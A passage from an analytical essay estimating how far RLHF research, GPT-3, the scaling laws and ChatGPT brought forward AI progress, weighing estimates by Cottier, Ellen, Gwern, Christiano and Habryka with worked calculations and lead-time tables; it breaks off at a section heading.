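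The two effects can still differ in size, because a good substitute for one purpose may be useless for another. A company can get much of what it wants by training a model on well-written examples, but a researcher studying how an AI system learns to mislead the people rating it needs a system that learns from ratings. Several of the methods that Christiano hoped would improve on RLHF also need such a system, including debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. The value of a could therefore be small for products and close to 1 for safety research, and any years before chatbots were worth selling would count only for the research.

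Whoever develops a method first can also influence which version others adopt. Christiano wanted to steer people towards something cleaner than a collection of hacks, with a reward that developers could adjust. Habryka thinks this flexibility is a large part of RLHF's commercial value.

Christiano admits that the research gained less from its head start than he had hoped. Most of the work that built on RLHF went poorly with GPT-3 and seems to have started working only with later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results with models the size of Curie, a smaller relative of GPT-3, but he was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. By the time models were good enough for the research he had in mind, companies could also sell them. Safety researchers could have worked on approaches better suited to small models and let others develop RLHF when they needed it.

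## Scaling laws and GPT-3: measuring the lead over other laboratories

Unlike RLHF, GPT-3 has an explicit estimate of how much it sped up other laboratories' work. The estimate comes from Ben Cottier's December 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, which traces how other organisations came to have models like GPT-3. His best guess is that GPT-3 sped up work on large language models at DeepMind and Google by six months, and he is 90 percent confident that the true figure is between one and 18 months.

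Cottier first works out when a model of GPT-3's size was due and finds that GPT-3 came 11 months early. He then lowers this estimate to six months, based on interviews and his own judgment.

### When GPT-3 was due

Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Cottier took a public database of earlier AI systems, drew trend lines through their training computation, and extended each line until it reached GPT-3's figure. The answer depends heavily on which systems the line runs through, so he tried five lines:

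| Systems included | When the trend reaches GPT-3's computation | Months after GPT-3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, whole deep learning era | October 2021 | 17 | 0.4 |
| Language models, recent years only | February 2021 | 9 | 0.2 |
| All AI systems, recent years only | October 2026 | 75 | 0.1 |
| All AI systems, whole deep learning era | February 2023 | 33 | 0.2 |
| Unusually large systems only | March 2022 | 22 | 0.1 |

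The weighted average is

0.4 × 17 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.1 × 75 + 0.2 × 33 + 0.1 × 22 = 24.9 months,

so on the average trend GPT-3 was due in June 2022.

Cottier thinks experts would have expected it sooner than that, because the largest model of any year uses far more computation than the trend line through typical models. Language models with ten times the computation given by the line were common, so he asked when the line would reach a tenth of GPT-3's computation. He got late July 2020, only two months after the GPT-3 paper.

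He also had the opinion of a researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety laboratory and whom he doesn't name. This person thought GPT-3 had probably "pushed other labs in this direction about a year earlier". Cottier gave the average trend a weight of 0.3, the upper range of the trend 0.5 and the researcher's opinion 0.2:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months.

He gives a 90 percent interval of 5 to 17 months.

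### How fragile the eleven months are

The 75-month figure has a weight of only a tenth but contributes 7.5 of the 25 months in the average trend. Cottier excludes it when he calculates the spread of the estimates but keeps it in the average. Removing it and rescaling the other four weights to add up to one lowers the average trend to 19 months and the overall estimate from 11 months to about 9.

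The estimate with the most weight depends on another choice, which is how far above the line a leading project can be before it counts as early. The main trend for language models grew 6.3-fold a year and reached GPT-3's figure 17 months late, so GPT-3 was about 14 times above the line when it appeared. If observers should have expected the largest model to be x times above the line, GPT-3 was early by

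12 × log₁₀(14/x) / 0.8 months,

where 0.8 is the trend's yearly growth in powers of ten. Cottier's choice of 10 for x gives two months. Choosing 3 instead gives ten months and raises the overall estimate to 15. One earlier system, Google's translation model of 2016, was more than 300 times above the line. Cottier set it aside as too unusual, but anyone who took it as a guide would conclude that GPT-3 wasn't early at all.

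The interval is also too narrow. Without the outlier, Cottier's trend estimates had a standard deviation of 10 months, and he treated 10 months on either side as a 90 percent interval. In a normal distribution, one standard deviation on either side covers only about 68 percent, and a 90 percent interval needs about 16 months on either side. Correcting this widens his overall range of 5 to 17 months to roughly 1 to 21 months. Cottier also says the range should be wider, but because two of his three estimates use the same data and trend.

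Another problem is that the unnamed researcher's opinion concerns how much GPT-3 hurried other laboratories rather than when such a model was due. Cottier acknowledges this, but he cites the same remark again when he estimates how much GPT-3 hurried them, so he counts it twice.

### From eleven months to six

A model can arrive ahead of a trend without changing what anyone else does, so Cottier estimated the effect on DeepMind and Google by adjusting the 11-month figure based on what people at the laboratories had told him.

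Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on language models, thought GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not surprising. She said that somebody else "would have inevitably reached the same scale", though she couldn't guess when. Google clearly had the resources before OpenAI did, but she didn't know whether it would have made such a model a priority.

Geoffrey Irving said that people at DeepMind began scaling up language models soon after he moved there from OpenAI in October 2019. He said GPT-3 then "did add an organizational push" towards Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. Cottier couldn't tell whether the push came from inside knowledge before publication, from the paper, or from the excitement that followed.

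Cottier lowered the estimate because of Turc's view and because he thought the trend lines understated how interested the leading developers had become in language models since 2018. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about DeepMind's and Google's plans. Both adjustments seem reasonable, but neither involves a calculation, and the same evidence could support eight months about as well as six.

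Turc's evidence is weaker than it looks, since people can find a result unsurprising without having been about to produce it. Google's own use of computation is better evidence that the effect was small. Its chatbot Meena, which the company described in January 2020, took 1.1 × 10²³ operations to train, more than a third of GPT-3's total. If Google had then increased its computation at the rate of the main trend, it would have reached GPT-3's figure in mid-August 2020. But Google had used that computation to train a model for conversation, and might not have noticed what a general model of that size could do.

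Irving also told Cottier that the early work at DeepMind was meant to provide language models for alignment research. DeepMind, the laboratory closest behind OpenAI, was therefore scaling up partly for the sake of safety, influenced by Irving, who had helped develop RLHF at OpenAI. Researchers estimating what would have happened without OpenAI can treat DeepMind as the replacement, but if they also remove all other safety-motivated work, they have to allow for a longer wait.

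### What the gap to Gopher measures

The gap between GPT-3 and Gopher leaves out how much GPT-3 hurried DeepMind. Suppose a rival finishes g months after the leader, and the leader's example brought the rival's result forward by h months. Without the leader, the rival would have finished

g + h months

after the leader's date. The observed gap is only g.

Even g depends on which dates one compares. Cottier thinks GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, though OpenAI published it only in May 2020. DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours in November and December 2020 and published it a year later. The last column adds his estimate of six months for h:

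| Dates compared | Observed gap | Gap without GPT-3's influence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's publication to the end of Gopher's training | 7 months | 13 months |
| End of training for both | 14 months | 20 months |
| Publication of both | 19 months | 25 months |

DeepMind had a better model seven months after the world learned of GPT-3. The 14-month figure is the better measure of OpenAI's technical lead. The 19-month figure matters more for outsiders, who can't use or study a model they have never heard of.

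The observed gap can also be longer than the real lead. A laboratory about to announce a similar model might have held it back after GPT-3 appeared and done more work on it first, to avoid looking like an imitator. Cottier thinks this is less than 50 percent likely, since the extra work would probably have taken under six months and nothing relevant came out in that time. The first model of GPT-3's type that another company publicly announced was HyperCLOVA, from South Korea's Naver, a year after the GPT-3 paper.

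One of Cottier's estimates is hard to reconcile with these dates. He uses six months both for the effect on DeepMind and Google and for how long the world would have waited for another such model, or for the scaling laws, if OpenAI had not published. For the model, this implies that somebody would have matched GPT-3 by November 2020 without its example. Even with that example, DeepMind did not finish training Gopher until December.

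If GPT-3 sped DeepMind up by six months, then without it DeepMind would have finished Gopher in June 2021, 13 months after the GPT-3 paper. Gopher took about twice as much computation as GPT-3, or roughly four months of growth on the main trend, so a model equal to GPT-3 might have come after nine months. Nine to thirteen months is therefore a better guess than six for how much later such a model would have arrived. Some people think nobody else would have scaled language models for years, in which case these figures are far too low.

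Such a model would also have become cheaper to train over time. Rethink Priorities estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, and that Meta spent about $1.7 million in 2022 on the final run for OPT-175B, its replica of GPT-3. Meta could use chips up to six times as efficient, as well as software and published knowledge that OpenAI had lacked. Some of that software and knowledge came from work that GPT-3 had encouraged, but the chips would have improved anyway, so a company put off by the price in 2020 would have had less reason to be in 2022.

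### The papers that OpenAI and DeepMind held back

OpenAI waited about seven months between training GPT-3 and publishing it. Cottier allows three months for testing the model and writing the paper, which leaves about four that OpenAI could have avoided. Part of the delay was deliberate. An OpenAI staff member told the researcher Toby Shevlane that delaying the paper "was one of the things we could do for AGI stuff", but added that a few months don't really count. Yet four months is two-thirds of the total effect Cottier attributes to GPT-3 at DeepMind and Google.

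If the paper itself spurred the rivals, publishing it four months earlier could have hurried them by up to ten months instead of six. But the paper may have mattered less than the publicity that followed. OpenAI deliberately wrote it in an unexciting way and didn't publish its usual blog post. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2 percent of their eventual peak for about six weeks, and peaked in the week of 19 July, after people with early access had posted examples of GPT-3 writing working code. Keeping the model from outside users for longer might therefore have slowed competitors more than delaying the paper did.

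The same staff member described the wait as nerve-racking, because a rival's paper could have come out first. So at least some people at OpenAI believed that others were close behind. If they were right, another laboratory would probably have done the same work soon afterward. But no other company announced such a model for a year. Cottier suspects that OpenAI could have waited longer and still published first, but he doesn't have enough evidence to be confident.

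DeepMind held Gopher back for longer. Cottier thinks its paper could have appeared nine months earlier. Irving told him that DeepMind withheld Gopher's weights, code and training data partly to limit the spread of things that could do harm without further alignment work, and Cottier guesses that the paper was late for the same reason. The paper contained much practical knowledge about training large models, so the delay probably slowed other developers too. An estimate of how much safety-motivated people sped up AI should subtract such delays, but nobody has estimated how large the subtraction should be.

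### Who had already found the scaling laws

DeepMind and Google had the engineers, data and computers to build a model like GPT-3. But according to Rethink Priorities, they did not appreciate how useful such models are or how predictably they improve with size. OpenAI's scaling laws showed how predictable the improvement is, but other researchers had already published much of that finding.

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu reported power laws similar to OpenAI's two years earlier, in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained models for translation, language, images and speech on increasingly large portions of their data, using about 50 years of processor time in total. In all four areas, the error fell smoothly along a power law as the data grew. For models that predict the next word, doubling the data multiplied the error by 2^−0.066,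 or 0.96. They could also predict how large a model each amount of data required. They concluded that in many practical settings, enlarging the data and the models would probably improve accuracy by a predictable amount.

This discovery was not entirely independent of OpenAI's, because Hestness and colleagues cite a 2016 speech recognition paper that Amodei co-wrote, which showed a similar pattern for a single size of model.

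Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, came closer still, in September 2019, four months before OpenAI's paper. They combined the effects of data and model size in one formula. In its simplest form, a model with m parameters, trained on n words or images, has an error of about

a·n^−α + b·m^−β + c,

where c is the error that remains however much one adds of either, and the other letters are constants to be found by experiment. The researchers tested a refined version on six collections of images and three of text. From models with up to a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, they predicted the error of the full-sized ones with an average discrepancy of less than 5 percent for both a standard image collection and a standard text collection.

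Their largest language model had 41 million parameters, while the largest that Kaplan and colleagues studied was 37 times that size. Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more training, which a laboratory needs to know when planning an expensive training run. They concluded that most of any increase in computation should go to a larger model, without dramatically increasing the data or the training time.

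The effect of data had been known since 2017 and a joint formula was available by 2019, so someone would probably have added computation within about a year. OpenAI's researchers may therefore have brought forward the scaling laws themselves by only a few months.

But knowing the laws wasn't enough to make a company act on them. Baidu had published the effect of data on language models in 2017, yet it built a model on GPT-3's scale, ERNIE 3.0 Titan, only after GPT-3 had appeared. The laws can also look discouraging, since Hestness and colleagues took their small exponents to mean that language models would need much more data to become much more accurate. OpenAI saw exponents of a similar size and decided that a much bigger model was worth paying for. The earlier papers are good evidence that someone else would have found the scaling laws, but much weaker evidence that someone else would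 have built GPT-3.

In 2022, DeepMind corrected OpenAI's advice in a paper on a model called Chinchilla. DeepMind found that developers should increase the data roughly in proportion to the size of the model. Cottier calculates that following this rule cuts the computation needed for a model as good as GPT-3 to about a third.

The correction shows that another laboratory could do this kind of research, although DeepMind had OpenAI's paper to start from. The correction also took two years, which suggests that few people were working on the problem. If so, another laboratory might have taken longer to find the original laws than the earlier papers imply.

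The mistake also reduced the benefit developers got from having the laws early. On the main trend, computation triples in about seven months, so a laboratory that followed OpenAI's advice lost roughly seven months of progress. It may still have gained overall if it wouldn't otherwise have built a large model.

### Lead times in 2025 and 2026

Lead times are now much shorter, at least over open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. OPT-175B, the first open-weight model to match GPT-3, came out 23 months after it. According to SemiAnalysis, open-weight models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, in July 2024, about 16 months after its release. They matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after its release.

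The most recent measurements are from December 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes the day on which each open-weight model became available and looks back to the first public proprietary model with at least the same score on a combined index of tests. By this method, these models were behind by:

| Open-weight model | Lag at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
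| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

An open-weight model's lag is smallest at release and then grows by a day every day until another open-weight model narrows it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Averages over time are therefore longer than lags at release. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average for 2026 at four months on its own capability index, up from the three months it reported earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

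Other tests give longer lags. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months when the test questions are public and eight to ten months when they are private. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, or the questions may have leaked into the training data. Barry finds a gap of six to seven months on computer security in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

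The choice of test can affect the measured lag more than any change over time. SemiAnalysis credits Llama 3.1 405B with catching up with GPT-3.5 Turbo after 16 months. On Raschka's index, the same model is 71 days behind the proprietary frontier, which is the time between GPT-4o's release and its own. His comparison starts in the month GPT-4o came out, so it would miss any earlier model that had already reached the same score. Even so, the lag has clearly shrunk since 2022, when it was nearly two years.

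The gap between the leading companies can be very small. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about which calculations are fundamentally hard, and OpenAI released its own later that day. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) thought the two proofs used similar techniques and noted that Anthropic's result was slightly stronger. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models.

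OpenAI and Anthropic published on the same day but may have made their discoveries at different times. OpenAI might have finished its proof weeks earlier and released it when Anthropic's appeared, or either company might have heard that the other was close. The joint statement dates the cryptographic discoveries only to "recent months". But if either company had never done the work, the world would still have had the result from the other, weeks or months later at most.

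These cases also suggest that release dates are an unreliable guide to which laboratory is ahead. Both companies used unreleased models to find the weaknesses, and Raschka warns that laboratories may have privately reached the scores on his index earlier. GPT-3 also existed for about seven months before outsiders read about it.

Most individual results at leading laboratories are now highly replaceable because the gaps between laboratories are short. A researcher at one of them who declines to publish a new method or build a new model probably delays it by weeks if another leading company is working on it, and by a few months if only open-weight developers are. In 2020 the delay for GPT-3 was probably closer to a year.

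The same reasoning doesn't work for a whole company or group of companies. Open-weight developers learn from the leaders' products and publications, and can train their own models on answers from the leaders' models. In the formula g + h, their g is now three or four months, but h could be much larger. If the leading companies had all stopped a year ago, the open-weight models of December 2026 would probably be much less capable than they are.

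Today's short gaps between laboratories don't show that another laboratory was close behind OpenAI in 2020. There are more well-funded followers now partly because GPT-3 and ChatGPT led companies and investors to believe that large language models were worth the money.

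## Would anyone else have scaled language models? The case for an effect of years

The estimate that a model like GPT-3 would otherwise have come nine to thirteen months later assumes that DeepMind was already working towards one. Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, doubts that any other company would have scaled up language models so soon. In 2025 he guessed that OpenAI's existence had brought a product like ChatGPT forward by "at least a few years", which is the largest estimate in this debate. He thinks the group around Dario Amodei, which scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3 and then founded Anthropic, removed most of the obstacles.

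Ellen reaches his figure by going through the decisions that led to ChatGPT and asking whether anyone else would have made them, rather than by calculation. Most of his evidence comes from a book by the journalist Karen Hao. He says that he is making a case against Anthropic's founders and that his analysis isn't balanced.

A history of this kind can show that OpenAI would have been late without certain people, but the world could have reached a chatbot by another route. Suppose that OpenAI would have got there t₁ months after ChatGPT's actual release, Google t₂ months after it and some start-up t₃ months after it. The acceleration is then

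min(t₁, t₂, t₃).

If OpenAI would have needed three more years but Google only one, the acceleration is one year. To defend an effect of years, Ellen has to show that every route would have been slow.

### The decisions inside OpenAI

Amodei wanted to try RLHF on language models, but Alec Radford's first GPT was too weak for it, so the two worked together. Hao reports that Radford collected a larger and more varied text dataset while Amodei and other safety researchers trained increasingly large models, ending with GPT-2. GPT-2's success made many people at OpenAI reconsider their doubts about language models.

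Microsoft was about to supply OpenAI with a supercomputer containing ten thousand of Nvidia's best chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them at once for GPT-3. At the time, researchers considered a few dozen chips large-scale. Some colleagues doubted that this would work, and some wanted to scale up more gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should build the model as fast as possible but not release it immediately. According to a 2025 profile by Big Technology, OpenAI gave him 50 to 60 percent of its computing power for the project, which cost tens of millions of dollars.

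A rough calculation shows how much time his insistence could have saved. At the main trend's growth of 6.3-fold a year, the hundredfold increase in computation from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would have taken

log 100 / log 6.3 = 2.5 years.

Counting from GPT-2's announcement in February 2019, OpenAI would have had GPT-3 in August 2021, 15 months after it actually published the paper.

OpenAI would probably have moved faster than the trend even without Amodei, because other leaders also wanted a big jump. Hao says chief scientist Ilya Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling, co-founder Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and chief executive Sam Altman wanted to gamble as boldly as possible. None of them belonged to Amodei's group. Without that group, however, OpenAI might not have had a GPT-2 good enough to convince the doubters.

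Ellen also argues that without GPT-2, Microsoft might not have made its first investment in OpenAI, $1 billion in July 2019, and that OpenAI could then have run out of computing power. In Hao's account, Bill Gates was the only one of Microsoft's leaders still unconvinced. He wanted an AI model that could digest books and answer questions about them. In April 2019 a few OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle to show him an improved GPT-2, which impressed him just enough for the deal to go ahead.

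Gates has a smaller part in court filings from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that Gates wanted the company to "just do our own", according to the technology news site GeekWire. Nadella said that he and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, drove the decision because they found OpenAI's work on large language models more promising than other approaches.

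The language models probably mattered to the deal, whatever Gates thought of them. In 2017 Microsoft had turned down OpenAI's request for computing power to train a system that played video games. In early 2018 Scott complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs".

Scott's other reason for investing was fear of Google. He wrote in *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), an email exchange from that June, that Microsoft had needed about six months to reproduce BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters. Google had the model for at least six months before that. Scott thought Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. That month, GeekWire reports, he warned Microsoft's board that building its own programme without OpenAI would be "time-consuming and risky".

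Microsoft would therefore have been a slow replacement for OpenAI. But the emails also show that Google was already ahead of Microsoft in 2019, was moving on to larger language models, and was using them to improve its search engine and Gmail.

OpenAI might even have managed without Microsoft's $1 billion investment. That investment made up 85 percent of the money in OpenAI's new for-profit company, which implies that other investors had put in about $176 million. This would have paid for GPT-3, though perhaps not for salaries and the rest of the research as well. OpenAI had already used computing power from Amazon and Google as well as Microsoft, so it could have found that elsewhere. The supercomputer that Microsoft and OpenAI built within six months of the deal would have been harder to replace.

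### The 2020 argument about conviction

In the summer of 2020, soon after the GPT-3 paper, people were already arguing about whether anyone else would have scaled language models. Gwern had the most influential view. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3, he argues that neural networks gain new abilities as they absorb more data and computation. He added in an online discussion that only OpenAI believed this strongly enough to bet on it.

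Google had two AI laboratories, and Gwern thought neither would bet on scaling language models. He considered Google Brain too practical for such expensive speculation, and he thought DeepMind expected to build intelligence piece by piece, using the brain as a guide. Both could easily afford a model like GPT-3, but in his view they lacked "the courage of their convictions".

He supported this with the example of AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, which needed only about $1,000 of hardware. Many companies could have paid for something similar years or even decades earlier, but nobody did until it was cheap enough for a few enthusiasts to try.

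A commenter replied that companies didn't need a theory of intelligence to notice that bigger models worked better. Nvidia had trained an 8.3-billion-parameter model almost as an afterthought, and Microsoft seemed to have built the 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG mainly to test its training software. The commenter expected such companies to reach the same scale one paper at a time and put the difference at "a handful of years" at most.

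The commenter who criticized Gwern's argument also allowed for a delay of years, but disagreed about whether it mattered. Gwern thought a few years would decide who got to powerful AI first and would be a large part of the time remaining. The commenter agreed with the first point but doubted that the gap would make much difference to alignment research, giving the example of OpenAI building AGI in 2024 instead of someone else building it in 2026.

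The growth of models before GPT-3 suggests a shorter delay than either of them had in mind. The largest ordinary language model went from 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019 to 17 billion in February 2020, an elevenfold increase. At that rate, the largest model would have had about 190 billion parameters by February 2021, slightly more than GPT-3. But other developers were trying to beat GPT-2, so this growth doesn't show how fast models would have grown without OpenAI.

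The growth also paused. Eighty-six days after the GPT-3 paper, Gwern pointed out that nobody had announced a new model even as large as Turing-NLG. He left out Google's GShard, which was larger but used only some of its parameters for each word.

Gwern's argument allows a rough estimate of the delay. He thought scaling happens once resources multiplied by conviction pass some threshold. If a company is willing to pay only a third as much as OpenAI for a large model, it has to wait until the price falls to a third. Rethink Priorities estimated that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for Meta's replica about two years later, a sevenfold fall. At that rate the company waits a little over a year. A company willing to pay a tenth as much as OpenAI waits more than two years. These waits are probably underestimates, because the price would have fallen more slowly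 without GPT-3.

He was wrong about DeepMind, which had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3 became public. By 2022 he acknowledged that both of Google's laboratories had moved a long way towards scaling. But DeepMind wasn't an independent replacement for OpenAI. Hao reports that Geoffrey Irving brought a memo from OpenAI arguing for larger language models and circulated it at DeepMind. Without OpenAI, DeepMind would have had neither the memo nor the example of GPT-3.

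### What rivals did after GPT-3

Ellen's best evidence is how little rival executives did even after they saw GPT-3. According to Hao, Jeff Dean, the head of Google Research, urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model. Google's leaders didn't take up the idea until ChatGPT alarmed them. Researchers at Meta asked for the resources to build large language models, but the company's leaders weren't interested, so the researchers gathered what computing power they could find.

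Chinese companies such as Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu treated large models as just another research project. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China, however good, would have received $1 billion for a technology without a clear use. Hao concludes that investors and other companies in Silicon Valley didn't commit that much before ChatGPT either.

Google's leaders partly confirm this. Co-founder Sergey Brin said in Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025) that the company "for sure messed up" by underinvesting in AI. Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* quotes him as saying that Google didn't take the Transformer very seriously and didn't necessarily invest in the computing power to scale it up. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, told Fortune (2026) that even Google didn't have enough computing power for two leading projects. Google merged its two AI laboratories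 only in 2023, after ChatGPT's release.

But other companies had started building large models. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in 2022 before ChatGPT, Gwern noted that several organisations had made their own versions of GPT-3 and that DeepMind and Google Brain were prioritising scaling. Google's PaLM was much larger than GPT-3. The shortage Hao describes was of very large investments and products for the public.

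This inaction supports Ellen's view that the rivals would have been slow on their own, since without GPT-3 they would have had even less reason to act. It also suggests that GPT-3 hurried them less than he implies. GPT-3 probably contributed to an early chatbot mainly by giving OpenAI itself a model to build on.

### When Google would have released a chatbot

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave a much lower figure than Ellen's. In NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*, he says that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". The chatbot still had many problems when ChatGPT came out, and he thought people would not have accepted one that flawed from Google.

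Pichai has an interest in making Google look close behind. But Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, and it could not have done so starting from nothing. Fortune (2023) reports that Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google executive, testified in the company's antitrust trial that Google had been "gradually developing" the technology out of public view.

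However, Google may have been unwilling to release the chatbot it had. The Justice Department argued at the same trial that Google hesitated until Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and plans for Bing became public. Brin says Google was too scared to release chatbots because they "say dumb things". That fear could have lasted for years if no competitor had released one first.

In his 2022 review, Gwern predicted that for the next two years the large companies would remain too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models, and that start-ups would produce the striking applications. He later called this his most important wrong prediction, because ChatGPT had panicked the large companies into changing course. But he may have been right about what would have happened without ChatGPT. His prediction supports Ellen's view of Google but not of start-ups, which had less reputation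 to lose and could hire Google's researchers.

Pichai was imagining a world without ChatGPT, not one without OpenAI, so his estimate of a few months also leaves out the effect of GPT-3. Ben Cottier estimated GPT-3's effect on Google and DeepMind at six months, with an upper limit of 18. If "a few months" means three to six, adding the two effects gives a delay of nine to twelve months using Cottier's central estimate and up to two years using his upper limit. Google's caution could have lengthened the delay, though a bold start-up could have shortened it. A delay of one to two years without OpenAI therefore seems more likely than Ellen's "at least a few", though three years is quite possible.

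### How much of the delay to credit to safety-motivated people

Ellen's figure covers everyone at OpenAI, including people he doesn't count as part of the safety community. He points out that Sutskever officially directed the scaling of OpenAI's models and that Radford led the work with Amodei. Altman raised the money. Without Amodei's group, these people would still have had the first GPT, a belief in larger models and a strong desire to beat Google.

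The group's own effect must therefore be smaller than OpenAI's. OpenAI might have lost 15 months by scaling gradually, and this is a reasonable upper estimate of the group's effect on GPT-3 unless the company would have given up on language models. Ellen considers that plausible because OpenAI was losing money and trying several unprofitable kinds of research. But a delay to GPT-3 might not have delayed ChatGPT as much, because ChatGPT came 30 months later and OpenAI could have used some of that time to catch up.

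The answer changes again if one counts the founding of OpenAI as safety-motivated. Musk funded it partly because he feared what AI could do and what Google might do with it. Safety concerns would then be responsible for the whole one to two years, even though many of the people who did the work didn't share them. Ellen blames Amodei's circle for most of the effect, but if he counted OpenAI's founding as safety-motivated, he would have to shift much of that blame to Musk.

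None of these figures measures how much sooner powerful AI will arrive. If chatbots had come two years later, developers might have made up some of the lost time by using the better chips available by then. Ellen objects that the supply of chips depended on OpenAI, whose demand for computing power led Microsoft to build more data centres and Nvidia to increase production.

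## Turning investment into weeks: the dispute over ChatGPT

Early in 2023, in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka and Christiano tried to estimate how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because OpenAI had released ChatGPT. They first estimated how much money the release had drawn into AI, and then how much time that money would save. In a rare direct comparison, they converted the same sum into weeks, with Christiano arriving at one to four and Habryka at eight to sixteen.

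### How $10 billion became 2 to 5 percent

Habryka first guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities research, on top of the effect of GPT-3. He thought it had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He credited at least half of this to RLHF, which Christiano disputed.

Christiano called the $10 billion figure "totally unreasonable". He doubted that ChatGPT's reception had raised even OpenAI's valuation by that much, because investors also valued its programming model Codex, its image generator DALL-E and the forthcoming GPT-4. Habryka replied that he meant investment across the industry, and that most of the increase was probably at Google and other AI companies. Christiano also thought that even without ChatGPT, people would soon have noticed how good language models had become, probably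 when GPT-4 came out. He therefore preferred to ask how much sooner investment had come because of ChatGPT.

He then asked Habryka how much the world would invest in AI in 2023. Habryka guessed $200 billion to $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to start-ups and other new organisations and the rest spent inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. Christiano hadn't realised that Habryka was defining AI investment so broadly. He said he would probably agree that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to a total of that size, an increase of 2 to 5 percent.

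They agreed partly because the claim had changed. Habryka's original claim was about capabilities research, but his total also included Tesla's and governments' spending on AI. If only a tenth of that total went to capabilities research, an extra $10 billion would increase such research by 20 to 50 percent. Christiano accepted only the much weaker claim about AI investment of every kind.

Another commenter thought the total was too high. If four big technology companies each invested $50 billion in a year, and spent two dollars on equipment for every dollar on salaries, each could hire about 55,000 people at a salary of $300,000. These companies had only about 100,000 to 200,000 employees each. The commenter guessed that the four would invest about $50 billion combined.

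### From a percentage to a number of weeks

Christiano guessed that raising total investment by 2 to 5 percent would bring powerful AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. He gave no calculation but said the answer depends on how fast investment is growing, how much of that growth would happen anyway, how quickly returns diminish and how much skilled people matter.

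A simple formula, which neither of them used, gives similar results. Suppose investment grows by a fraction g each year and AI's progress depends only on how high investment is. If investment rises by a fraction x and stays that much higher, it reaches every later level sooner by

ln(1 + x) / ln(1 + g) years.

The table applies this to increases of 2 and 5 percent:

| Yearly growth | Time saved by 2% more | Time saved by 5% more |
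|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 weeks | 6.3 weeks |
| 70% | 1.9 weeks | 4.8 weeks |
| 100% | 1.5 weeks | 3.7 weeks |
| 150% | 1.1 weeks | 2.8 weeks |

The growth rates of 50 and 100 percent are illustrations, but the other two come from measurements. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* finds that capital spending by five of the largest data-centre companies has grown by 70 percent a year since that release. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by about 150 percent a year since 2024. The same percentage increase in investment saves less time when growth is fast, because investment would soon have reached the higher level anyway.

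The formula assumes that all the relevant growth comes from money. If only half does, and the rest comes from ideas and people that would have appeared at the same rate anyway, the time saved also halves. With investment doubling every year, a 2 to 5 percent increase then saves five days to two weeks. This is close to Christiano's one to two weeks, so he may have made a similar adjustment.

An increase that lasts only one year needs a different calculation. If progress depends on all the money spent so far, an extra $10 billion saves the time the industry takes to spend that amount. At Habryka's $200 billion to $500 billion a year, that was 7 to 18 days. The time shrinks as spending grows. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX expect their capital spending to total up to $828 billion in 2026.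 At that rate they spend $10 billion in less than four and a half days, which fits Christiano's "less than a week".

Christiano estimated that the ChatGPT release as a whole brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, though he said he hadn't thought about it much. He gave a wider range because he expected the release to have accelerated AI in ways besides raising investment. He also suggested that the number of people entering the field might matter more than the lost weeks.

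### Why Habryka's estimate is higher

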